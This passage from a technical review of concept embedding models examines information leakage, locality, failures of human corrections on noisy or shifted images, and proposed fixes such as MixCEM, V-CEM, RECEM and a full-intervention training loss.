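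The results for real CEMs were much less uniform. Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on the generated numbers and on CUB, where it was stronger with a high concept-loss weight and a high RandInt rate. They did not find it on either set of shapes or on the skin lesions. They suggest that similar mechanisms may help explain why CEMs trained with RandInt respond well to corrections, while those trained without it respond only mildly. The evidence does not show how much of the response comes from alignment leakage and how much from legitimate use of the concept.

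### Good corrections despite leakage

In a scalar model, correcting a concept erases any information leaked through its value, so a falling intervention curve is a clear sign that the label predictor depended on leaked information. A rising curve is weaker evidence that it did not, because a scalar model can leak a little and still become more accurate when its concepts are corrected.

The curve is even less informative for a CEM, because the vector that a correction selects can contain just as much extra information as the mixture it replaces. When Parisini and colleagues corrected every concept, CEMs with severe leakage could match the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. This can happen because both embeddings reveal the label, or because the aligned one reveals more. High accuracy does not show in either case that the label predictor used the concept's meaning.

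Suppose a birder confirms white wings and the model's answer changes from "crow" to "gull". The active embedding may also encode the beak, the feet and the species itself, and any of these may have caused the change, so the birder can't conclude that the model identified the gull by its white wings. The intervention curve can't distinguish these causes because it measures only whether the answer improved.

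Averaging also hides increases in loss partway through correction. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid bottlenecks on CUB, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. They trained one group of hybrids to predict well once every concept had been corrected, and tracked the loss over 512 random orders of correction. The average loss was slightly lower with all concepts corrected than with none, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

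Most of these setbacks were small, with an average maximum increase in loss of 0.0054. They also occurred in hybrids, so they don't show how often CEMs behave this way. But users usually correct only a few concepts, and a curve averaged over many correction orders can rise steadily even if some orders temporarily make predictions worse.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs "favour accuracy over interpretability" and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses such as medicine. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, 2025) cites their work and suggests that CEMs may be even less interpretable than scalar models. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that not all leakage is a defect, because some of it is useful when concepts are missing. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, that a CEM's concept probabilities and intervention curve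 don't show what its vectors contribute to an answer.

### Relations between concepts

If vectors contain information about other concepts, related concepts might have similar vectors. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested this in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. A CEM computes each concept's vector anew for every image, so they averaged a concept's vectors over the training images in which it was present.

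The simplest test used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. "Digit 2" and "colour 2" always occurred together, so each should have been the other's nearest neighbour. This was true for 87% of concepts in the CEM and for 100% with two other methods of deriving concept vectors. The CEM's result varied between runs by about 19 percentage points either way, so some runs probably recovered every pair.

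On CUB and a dataset of simple shapes, retraining the CEM with a different random seed, or adding a little noise to the images and labels, often changed which concepts it represented as most similar. When Raman and colleagues grouped the CUB concepts by their similarity in the CEM, the groups had no clear structure, while groups based on how often concepts occurred together made sense to a human reader.

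These similarities also worked poorly for correcting concepts. Raman and colleagues had a simulated expert supply some concept values, then filled in each remaining concept by averaging the values of the most similar concepts already supplied. Using similarities from the concept labels improved the CEM's accuracy on CUB when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. Using similarities from the CEM's own vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

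This is compatible with the evidence for interconcept leakage because the two tests measure different things. A CEM's vectors can contain a lot of information about other concepts without their positions reflecting how those concepts relate. For example, a network can extract information about webbed feet from the "white wings" vector even if that vector is far from the one for webbed feet. Each concept has its own embedding layers, and no part of the training loss rewards similar vectors for related concepts. Averaging also removes differences between images, which carry much of the extra information.

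### Looking at the right part of the image

The leakage scores measure what information a representation contains, but not which part of the image that information came from. A model might predict "black tail" accurately from the bird's head. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its prediction of the concept.

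One of their tests searches for the changes outside the region that alter the prediction most. They ran it on synthetic images of triangles and squares, where the shape in one position reveals nothing about the others. Such changes could move a CEM's concept probabilities by 0.72 on average, and a seven-layer scalar model's by 1.00, the maximum possible. All the models had perfect accuracy on the task.

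A more realistic test covers part of the image. A concept's probability should change a lot when its own region is covered and very little when an unrelated concept's region is covered. Raman and colleagues ran this test on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Each cell gives two average changes in probability, the first from covering the relevant region and the second from covering an irrelevant one.

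| Images | Scalar CBM | CEM | ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.384 / 0.329 |
| CUB | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.008 / 0.007 |
| COCO | 0.144 / 0.095 | 0.024 / 0.020 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On CUB, covering the tail changed a CEM's prediction about the tail barely more than covering another part of the bird did. The scalar model and ProbCBM had the same problem. On the synthetic shapes, the CEM did much worse than the scalar model, which responded strongly to the relevant shape and only weakly to the others.

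Raman and colleagues interpret their results more favourably for the newer models, mainly because the searched-for changes affected those models less. They suggest that richer representations may help a model distinguish between concepts, but the covering test gives little support for this in CEMs. On CUB and COCO, covering the subject of a concept barely changed the CEMs' predictions, so those predictions are steady but not based mainly on the subject.

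The CUB labels encourage this behaviour because a network that recognises the species can infer the tail colour without using the tail. Locality also improved in the scalar models when Raman and colleagues trained them on more varied combinations of concepts, which make it harder to infer one concept from another. A birder who sees "black tail: 95%" therefore can't assume that the model used the tail.

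## Noisy and shifted inputs

The extra information in a CEM's vectors usually helps it predict the right label for ordinary photographs. When a photograph is noisy, though, the vectors can lead to a wrong label even after a person has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues described this failure in April 2025 and named it leakage poisoning. It affects inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, such as grainy x-rays or birds against unfamiliar backgrounds.

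### Why corrections stop working

Corrections should be especially useful on noisy or shifted inputs. A radiologist can often read a grainy x-ray that confuses a model, and can correct the concepts the model gets wrong. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on clean images and added salt-and-pepper noise to the test images, setting up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum.

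On CUB, the noise cut a scalar CBM's accuracy from 71.0% to 14.4%. After a simulated expert had corrected every concept, the model scored 98.0% on clean and noisy images alike. CEMs did not recover in this way. These are the label accuracies on CIFAR-10 as the expert corrected more of its 143 concepts:

| Concepts corrected | Scalar CBM, clean | Scalar CBM, noisy | CEM, clean | CEM, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
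| 20% | 81.6% | 51.3% | 83.4% | 42.2% |
| 60% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 88.2% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 75.3% |

A scalar CBM recovers because its corrections do not depend on the image. Once every concept is correct, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy image of a bird as for a clean image of the same species.

Correcting a concept in a CEM selects a vector that the backbone has computed from the noisy image. In photograph A of the earlier example, the active embedding for "white wings" was (3, 1), and the label weights (1, −1) turned it into an 88% probability of a gull. Suppose noise changes that embedding to (−2, 4). When a birder correctly confirms the white wings, the logit is −6 and the probability of a gull is 0.2%, because the label predictor has not been trained to handle such a vector.

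A two-dimensional map of the CEM's bottlenecks showed the same problem. Clean and noisy bird photographs formed separate groups and stayed separate after the expert corrected every concept. Hybrid bottlenecks have a similar weakness because corrections leave their free units unchanged. With 80% of the CUB concept groups corrected, a hybrid scored 96.9% on clean images and 87.6% on noisy ones, while the scalar model scored 97.3% and 96.6%.

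### A minimum for corrected accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned the lesson into a requirement called bounded intervenability. For any set S of corrected concepts and any kind of test input, it demands that

accuracy after correcting S ≥ accuracy of the best prediction from the true values of S alone.

The right-hand side refers to the ordinary data, so noise in the test images does not lower it. In the CelebA task, for example, the six labelled attributes alone allow an accuracy of at least 25%. A model that also receives a very noisy photograph of the face should do no worse; if its accuracy is lower, the user would get better predictions from the six attributes alone.

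The researchers also want label accuracy to stay about the same whichever concepts have labels, a property they call completeness-agnosticism. The two aims conflict because a model can make up for missing concepts only if information from the image still reaches the label predictor after a correction, and that information may be harmful when the image is noisy.

Checking the requirement exactly would take a separate predictor for every possible set of corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead trained one small network to predict the label from true concept values, hiding each value with 25% probability. On CUB, this network almost always saw between 70 and 98 of the 112 concepts during training. It may therefore underestimate how accurately a person could predict the label from only ten or twenty concepts, which would make the requirement look easier to meet after few corrections.

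### Fixed and input-dependent parts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM) to satisfy both aims. It splits each embedding into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image, and it shrinks the second part when the model's prediction of the concept is uncertain.

The fixed parts are two global embeddings per concept, ḡ⁺ for "present" and ḡ⁻ for "absent". The model learns them in training and uses the same ones for every image. A linear layer then computes two residuals, r⁺(x) and r⁻(x), from the backbone's code for the image x. The concept probability comes from the sums of the two parts:

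p = σ(v · [ḡ⁺ + r⁺(x), ḡ⁻ + r⁻(x)]),

where all concepts share the weights v, as in a CEM.

Next, the model multiplies the residuals by a gate:

c⁺ = ḡ⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

c⁻ = ḡ⁻ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁻(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the concept probability in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. As in a CEM, the model mixes c⁺ and c⁻ by p, and a linear layer predicts the label.

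For p = 0.95, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286, so the gate is 0.714 and 71% of the residual gets through. For p = 0.5, the gate is 0 and only the global embedding remains. The gate uses entropy because, in the CUB tests, a CEM's concept probabilities were much less certain on noisy images than on clean ones.

A correction changes p only in the mixing step, and the gate still uses the model's own estimate. A corrected p of 1 has zero entropy, so if the gate used it, every correction would open the gate fully and let in the residual of a noisy image.

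In the gull example, let the global embedding for white wings be (2, 1). The residual is (1, 0) for the clean photograph and (−4, 3) for the noisy one. Without a gate, adding each residual to the global embedding would give the embeddings from above, (3, 1) and (−2, 4). The birder has confirmed the white wings in both photographs.

| Photograph | Model's own p | Gate | Vector after correction | Probability of "gull" |
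|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.71 | (2.71, 1) | 85% |
| Noisy, model unsure | 0.5 | 0 | (2, 1) | 73% |
| Noisy, model overconfident | 0.95 | 0.71 | (−0.85, 3.14) | 2% |

The last row shows the design's main risk. The gate works only if the model has low confidence when it should, but neural networks often have high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore calibrate the concept probabilities after training with Platt scaling. They freeze the rest of the model and fit two numbers per concept, a and b, which replace the concept's logit z with az + b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and the gate falls from 0.71 to 0.31. Calibration helped on noisy images, particularly on the reduced versions of CUB and AwA2, but the fit uses ordinary validation images, so it doesn't guarantee suitable uncertainty on noisy ones. Calibration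 made results worse on CelebA, and the researchers left it out there. They suspect the model was not overconfident to begin with, because the face attributes are hard to predict.

### Training the fixed part

A closed gate is useful only if the global embeddings can predict the label without help. MixCEM's training loss has a third term for this purpose:

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + λ_c · L_concept(c, p) + λ_p · L_task(y, f(ḡ)).

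The first two terms are those of a CEM. In the third, called the prior loss, ḡ is a bottleneck built entirely from global embeddings, with ḡ⁺ or ḡ⁻ selected for each concept according to its true value. The label predictor f must predict the label from ḡ without any information from the image. The weight λ_p was 1 on every task except CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1.

With a linear label predictor, the score that this bottleneck gives a class is

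Σᵢ wᵢ·ḡ⁻ᵢ + Σᵢ cᵢ · wᵢ·(ḡ⁺ᵢ − ḡ⁻ᵢ).

The first sum is a constant and the second is a weighted sum of true concept values. MixCEM therefore contains the label predictor of an independently trained scalar CBM, and falls back on it when every gate is closed and every concept has been corrected. Like that model, the fallback cannot represent rules such as XOR.

On each training pass, the prior loss trains the model as if it had received every correction. This probably explains why MixCEM responds to corrections on ordinary images at least as well as IntCEM. MixCEM also uses RandInt, but RandInt helps much less here than it does in a CEM.

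When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set the weight of the concept loss to zero on the reduced CUB task, MixCEM predicted concepts less accurately but still improved a lot when its concepts were corrected. The prior loss had trained the label predictor to use each concept to identify the species, whether or not the model could recognise that concept in a photograph.

MixCEM also drops residuals at random during training, setting each concept's residual to zero with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the task. The label predictor therefore learns to work with some gates closed and others open. At test time, MixCEM averages the label predictions from 50 bottlenecks, each with a different random set of residuals dropped. Dropping residuals made little difference on the reduced CUB task, except at a rate of 1, which removes them all and lowers accuracy before any correction.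 On CelebA, it clearly improved the response to corrections on noisy images.

### Noise and other image changes

The largest gains were on the reduced AwA2 task, which has only nine labelled concepts. On noisy photographs, MixCEM's accuracy rose from 16.7% with no corrections to 59.0% with 60% of the concept groups corrected and 83.7% with all of them corrected. Its largest leads were about 48 percentage points over a CEM and 41 over an IntCEM.

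Before any correction, the CEM was slightly ahead, at 17.4%, so MixCEM's advantage on this task comes from how it uses a person's answers. After full correction, MixCEM reached 98.0% on clean photographs, 14 points more than on noisy ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable because noise removes useful information, but harmful residuals may account for the rest.

Among the models that can make up for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually met the minimum for corrected accuracy, though it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to unreliable concept labels, which come from another AI model on CIFAR-10 and from subjective human judgements on CelebA. On CelebA and the reduced AwA2 task, a fully corrected MixCEM beat the estimated best prediction from the concepts alone, so it must also have extracted useful information from the noisy images.

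The researchers also varied the amount of noise on the reduced CUB task. With up to 5% of colour values corrupted, MixCEM identified 29.7% of species before any corrections and the CEM identified 24.1%. Both score about 74% on clean photographs, so even mild noise lowered their accuracy by at least 44 points. Without corrections, MixCEM was the most accurate model up to a noise level of 10%. At higher levels, it was no more accurate than the others before corrections, but corrections still improved it more.

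Blurring, shrinking, rotating and rescaling the images gave similar results. On photographs shrunk to a quarter of their size, a fully corrected MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than a CEM or an IntCEM. The researchers also trained models to judge sums of 11 handwritten digits, with labels for five of the digits, and tested the models on photographs of house numbers. After all corrections, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's and 7 above IntCEM's, but only 3 above that of ProbCBM, whose anchors are the same for every image. The lead over the CEM is weak evidence, because the researchers found it hard to get a CEM to work on this task at all.

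### Misleading backgrounds

A background can mislead a model even when the bird is clear, whereas noise makes the whole image harder to read. TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that Koh and colleagues built, pairs each species with one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. For instance, all the yellow-headed blackbirds appear on aircraft carriers in the training set and in saunas in the test set, so a model that has learned to associate aircraft carriers with blackbirds will fail.

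With a reduced concept list, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the new backgrounds before and after corrections. After full correction, it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points.

With the full concept list, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM before any correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that global embeddings block information unrelated to the concepts, which forces a model to represent birds the same way against every background. That would explain why ProbCBM and the scalar CBM beat MixCEM here, but not why the hybrid did, since its free units can encode the background. Another possible reason is that MixCEM's gate stays open because the bird is still sharp, so the model may remain confident about its concepts while the residuals carry information about the sauna.

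Once corrections began, only MixCEM and IntCEM stayed above the required minimum on both versions of TravelingBirds.

### Costs that the designers acknowledge

MixCEM's concept predictions are slightly less accurate than a CEM's on most ordinary test sets. It also trains more slowly, taking 50 seconds per epoch on CUB compared with 30 for a CEM. The researchers describe it as significantly faster to train than IntCEM, but on CUB the difference was about four seconds, which is less than the variation between runs. Prediction takes about 4% longer than with a CEM.

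MixCEM can also be trained with IntCEM's method, which teaches it to select the next concept for human input. On noisy bird images and unfamiliar backgrounds, the combined model using this learned policy improved faster than any other model tested. IntCEM with its own policy remained better in some tests with a complete concept list and ordinary images, so someone sure of both conditions would have little reason to switch to the combined model.

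### Pulling embeddings towards a fixed centre

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) also found that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on noisy inputs. Their Variational Concept Embedding Model (V-CEM) removes the image's influence completely when a person corrects a concept.

Each concept has two learned centres, μ⁺ and μ⁻, which are the same for every input. The model assumes that embeddings scatter around μ⁺ when the concept is present and around μ⁻ when it is absent, with a variance of 1 in every direction. This assumed distribution is called the prior, and it depends on the concept alone. The embedding that the model actually uses comes from a second normal distribution, whose centre μ̂(x) and variances s² depend on the input x and the concept. A penalty in the training loss measures how far the second distribution is from the first:

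½ · (‖μ̂(x) − μ‖² + Σ (s² − 1 − ln s²)),

where μ is μ⁺ or μ⁻ according to the concept's value and the sum runs over the embedding's coordinates.

If μ⁺ is (2, 1), the centre for photograph A is (3, 1) and both variances are 1, the penalty is 0.5. De Santis and colleagues weight it by 0.05, so this concept adds 0.025 to the loss. This is small enough to allow slight departures from μ⁺ that help identify the label. With a weight of zero, the model behaves much like a CEM. As the weight grows, it becomes more like a scalar CBM, responding better to corrections but losing accuracy on ordinary data.

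In V-CEM, a correction replaces the whole embedding with μ⁺ or μ⁻, as in ProbCBM. Once a person has corrected every concept, noise can therefore no longer reduce accuracy, but missing concepts limit it again. Unlike ProbCBM, V-CEM trains all its parts together, so its uncorrected embeddings can learn to make up for missing concepts.

De Santis and colleagues tested V-CEM on three image tasks and two text tasks. The image tasks are telling odd digits from even ones, adding two digits, and predicting three attributes of a face from seven others. The text tasks are judging whether restaurant and film reviews are favourable, using concepts such as good service or acting. The table shows label accuracy without noise. It includes two scalar CBMs, one with a linear label predictor and one with a two-layer network.

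| Task | Scalar, linear | Scalar, two-layer | CEM | ProbCBM | V-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Digit sums | 44.2% | 68.6% | 69.8% | 27.3% | 73.1% |
| Faces | 49.8% | 51.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 63.7% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Film reviews | 87.3% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.9% | 87.9% |

V-CEM matches the CEM almost everywhere, so pulling embeddings towards a centre does little harm. On the digit sums, adding a second layer to the linear scalar model removes most of V-CEM's lead over it. The faces are a better test of missing information because the second layer barely helps there.

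In the noise tests, the researchers replaced a growing share of the input with random numbers and corrected the concepts the model then got wrong. The CEM hardly responded to corrections. V-CEM responded about as well as the scalar models and better than ProbCBM, except on film reviews, where ProbCBM was ahead. For text, the noise must have been added to the numerical features of each review, since words cannot be blended with random numbers. Such noise is quite unlike the misspellings or new subjects that occur in real use.

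A separate score measures how tightly embeddings cluster by predicted concept. It approaches 1 when the "present" and "absent" clusters are compact and far apart. On restaurant reviews, V-CEM scored 0.59 and the CEM scored 0.33. On faces, they scored 0.41 and 0.32. V-CEM's training penalty directly rewards compact clusters, so some improvement was to be expected.

De Santis and colleagues point out that V-CEM cannot recognise an unfamiliar input, and that the only input change they tested was random noise. The training penalty does not constrain embeddings at test time, so a noisy image can still push an uncorrected embedding far from its centre.

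### Separating out the background

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, tried to keep irrelevant information out of the embeddings during training. They compared a CEM's embeddings for images with the same bird on different backgrounds and found that many changed considerably. Their Reliability-Enhanced Concept Embedding Model (RECEM) adds two mechanisms to a CEM.

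The first adds a leftover vector to hold irrelevant features. An extra encoder produces this vector from the backbone's code, and a decoder has to reconstruct the code from the concept embeddings and the leftover vector. One penalty discourages statistical dependence between the embeddings and the leftover vector. A classifier is also trained to predict the species from the leftover vector, and the encoder is trained to make it fail.

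The second mechanism, concept mixup, makes embeddings of the same concept more alike. For each concept that is present, it blends the image's active embedding with the average active embedding over all examples that have the concept:

β · average + (1 − β) · own embedding.

The share β starts at zero and rises during training. The label predictor also has to predict the species from these blends. Blending needs true concept labels, so it can't directly protect the prediction for a new photograph.

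The three designs therefore limit the image's influence at different points:

| Model | Limit on an uncorrected concept | What a correction leaves in the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | none | an embedding computed from the image |
| MixCEM | residual shrinks as the model becomes less certain | a global embedding plus the gated residual |
| V-CEM | training penalty for distance from a fixed centre | the fixed centre alone |
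| RECEM | training losses that separate features and align embeddings | an embedding computed from the image |

A possible flaw in RECEM's first mechanism is that it encourages the concept embeddings to encode the background. Training moves information about the species out of the leftover vector and into the embeddings. If water in the background helps to identify ducks, it counts as information about the species, so this part of the training would favour putting it in the embeddings.

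Cai and colleagues trained their models on the original CUB photographs and tested them on birds with replaced backgrounds. This test is easier than the TravelingBirds test used for MixCEM, where every species had a misleading background during training.

| Model | Original backgrounds | Random new backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM, soft | 74.2% | 59.0% | 15.2 points |
| ProbCBM | 76.3% | 60.2% | 16.0 points |
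| CEM | 79.0% | 60.2% | 18.8 points |
| RECEM | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 points |

The CEM lost the most accuracy, and its lead over ProbCBM disappeared. RECEM started with higher accuracy than the scalar model, lost about as much, and kept its lead. It was also ahead on plain black backgrounds, with 65.0% against 62.1% for the CEM.

It is unclear which of RECEM's mechanisms is responsible for the improvement. Cai and colleagues removed parts of RECEM one at a time but measured the effect only on ordinary images, where each part contributed less than a point on CUB. They also tested corrections only on ordinary images. A corrected RECEM still passes on an embedding computed from the photograph, so it could suffer from leakage poisoning as a CEM does.

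## Whether the extra information should be removed or controlled

MixCEM and V-CEM limit how much information from the photograph reaches the label predictor, but both let some through. By 2026, researchers disagreed about whether a concept's representation should carry anything beyond the concept. Some wanted to remove the extra information because it hides the reasons for a prediction, while others wanted to keep it and control its effects because accurate predictions often depend on it.

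### The case for removal

Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can trace its output, deterministically and uniquely, to the values of meaningful concepts. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts are features that pathologists routinely assess in a biopsy, such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. If the biopsy image contains clues about spread, training can lead the concept representations to encode them.

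The visible concepts then no longer account for the recommendation, so a clinician cannot verify it by checking them. Correcting the grade may also change the recommendation through the hidden clues, for a reason unrelated to the grade's medical meaning.

Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train label predictors of increasing complexity on the true concept values. If none is accurate enough, the concepts are incomplete. Developers who cannot get more concept labels should then conclude that a concept-based model does not suit the task, at least with that dataset.

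In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the concept loss used in training, which rewards a representation for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. A representation could therefore encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the loss perfectly.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the representation's target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. If the representation stays close to its target, the concept's true value is enough to predict it, and the photograph adds little to the prediction. V-CEM applies a similar penalty, but with learned centres instead of fixed targets.

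Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty at several strengths on tasks where they withheld labels for some relevant properties. The first number in each cell is label accuracy. The second measures the extra information. It is the share of the uncertainty about the withheld properties that the representations remove beyond what the labelled concepts already remove.

| Task | Scalar CBM | CEM | Minimal model, weak penalty | Minimal model, strong penalty |
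|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 99.9% / 28.1% | 100.0% / 43.2% | 92.7% / 10.7% | 24.9% / 0.0% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 100.0% / 18.1% | 100.0% / 15.8% | 100.0% / 2.5% | 30.1% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% / 18.5% | 73.1% / 27.2% | 72.4% / 18.0% | 70.5% / 17.6% |
| CUB | 77.6% / 3.8% | 77.5% / 3.9% | 78.3% / 3.4% | 73.5% / 2.4% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% / 1.4% | 90.7% / 1.1% | 90.6% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 0.7% |

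The strong penalty removed all the extra information in the first two tasks, and accuracy collapsed. In both tasks, the model must identify an object's shape. The labelled concepts hardly predict shape, so Parisini and colleagues would rule out both tasks for a concept-based model. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a fault, since it shows that the model has stopped relying on information outside its concepts.

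On the photographs, the penalty reduced accuracy much less but also removed much less of the extra information. Even the strong penalty left nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. However, minimal models responded well to corrections. With a weak or medium penalty, they generally improved more than ordinary scalar models and stochastic ones, especially when only some concepts were corrected.

### The case for control

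Espinosa Zarlenga defended leakage in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, without claiming that it is always harmless. He argues that concepts are normally incomplete, so an accurate model must get the missing information from the input. In his view, generating concepts automatically with large AI models does not solve this, because the resulting concept-based models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He also cites user studies in which people prioritized accuracy over interpretability.

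He therefore proposes a standard for acceptable leakage, which he calls benign leakage. It divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. All the residuals together are R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain all the information about the label that the input has and the concepts lack.
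- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i. What a concept contributes to the label stays in the part that a correction changes.

The CelebA task, with six labelled attributes and two missing ones, shows how the conditions differ. If all eight attributes are independent, evenly split and clearly visible, residuals that encode the missing two satisfy sufficiency because they supply the two bits that the concepts lack.

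In this illustration, "smiling" is one of the labelled attributes, and its true value provides one more bit about the label to someone who knows the other five. If the residuals encode only the missing attributes, the correctable part for "smiling" also provides one bit, so localisation holds. If the residuals also encode smiling, the correctable part adds no information and localisation fails, although sufficiency still holds. The label predictor could then use the copy in the residuals instead of a person's corrected value.

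Even when both conditions hold, the label predictor may not use the correctable part properly. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and responsive to corrections.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the full-intervention loss. On each training example, the program replaces every concept with its true value, runs the label predictor again and measures the error:

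L_int = L_task(y, f(g(x) with every concept corrected))

The term has its own weight, λ_int. It needs only one more pass through the label predictor, and it increased a CEM's training time by about 10%.

For a given encoder, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, the information about the label that the residuals add to the concepts. Sufficiency requires this information too. In the CelebA example, H(Y | C) is two bits, and each missing attribute that the residuals encode lowers the minimum loss by one bit.

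The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough and that a correction cleanly separates the concept from the residual. It does not show that training produces localisation. To argue that it does, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. When the true value of "white wings" is already in the bottleneck, using it there is simpler than having the encoder work out the wing colour from the photograph and store it again among the residuals.

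One experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the reduced CUB task, which has 22 labelled concepts, and assigned each concept to one neuron near the end. No loss rewarded these neurons for predicting their concepts. The full-intervention loss only penalised wrong species predictions after the neurons were set to their concepts' true values. After training, the network responded to corrections, and the neurons predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%.

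Several earlier training methods resemble this loss. Independent training is the extreme case in which λ_int grows without limit, because its label predictor learns only from true concept values. RandInt corrects a random subset of concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga describes it as implicitly minimising the same loss. RandInt's resemblance is loose, however, because if each concept has a 25% chance of being corrected, all 22 are corrected together only about once in 18 trillion passes. MixCEM's prior loss is closer but stricter, because it also withholds the photograph.

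### Results with 22 bird concepts

On the reduced CUB task, jointly trained scalar models with logits, hybrids with 500 free units, and CEMs without RandInt gained almost nothing from corrections under their usual training. All three responded to corrections when trained with the full-intervention loss. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained the models on all 112 concepts, even the versions without this loss improved with corrections, though the CEM without RandInt improved only slightly. An incomplete set of concepts therefore seems to be a large part of the problem.

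The CEM result could instead come from alignment leakage, which Parisini and colleagues found in some CEMs and which the new loss could produce because it corrects every concept during training. A hybrid rules this out because a correction changes one number and leaves the free units untouched. The hybrid's response must therefore come from the weight on the concept itself, which makes it better evidence that control is possible.

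Espinosa Zarlenga compared the regularised hybrid with an independently trained scalar model:

| Measure | Hybrid with full-intervention loss | Independent scalar CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also had the higher average accuracy over the intervention curve. With several concepts corrected, it was more accurate than the scalar model with all 22 corrected.

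The 26-point gap before corrections is a strong practical argument for leakage, but missing concepts explain only part of the gap. Parisini and colleagues trained a multi-layer label predictor on the true values of 22 CUB concepts, and it identified 83.6% of the birds. A model that predicted these concepts perfectly could therefore beat the hybrid's 73.3%. Much of the independent model's shortfall must come from mistaken or uncertain concept predictions, or from a linear label predictor that doesn't use the concepts well, and the hybrid's free units help with those problems too.

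The effect is probably not specific to these 22 concepts, because four other tasks gave similar results. One used AwA2 with nine concepts, and another used SUN, a set of scene images with 717 categories and about 20 images in each. On SUN, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the free units on each training pass to stop the model from memorising images.

### What the largest weights reveal

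A model can be accurate and respond to corrections but still reach its answers in a way that its concepts do not explain. To test for this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' label predictors. Both are linear, so he listed each model's five largest weights for each species and counted how many the two lists shared.

On average, the regularised hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model. This was not statistically significantly different from the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random seeds. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01. The pattern held for longer lists. Since the hybrid had 522 units to choose from, 500 of them unlabelled, he took this as a strong sign that it uses concepts much as the independent model does.

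The test shows that the same concepts have large weights in both models, but it does not rule out a larger combined effect from the 500 free units. Suppose a species has five concept weights of 2 and 500 free-unit weights of 0.1. Changing all five concepts from 0 to 1 raises the species' score by 10, while raising every free unit by 1 raises it by 50. The free units would have the larger combined effect even though none of them would be among the top five weights.

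The size of a weight also doesn't reliably show how important a free unit is. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, but free units have no fixed scale. Multiplying a free unit's values by ten and dividing its weights by ten doesn't change any prediction, but it moves those weights down a ranking by size.

When two species share all 22 concept values, a model that predicts the concepts correctly can distinguish them only by its free units. This presumably happens fairly often, since a multi-layer label predictor given all the true values still misidentified about one bird in six.

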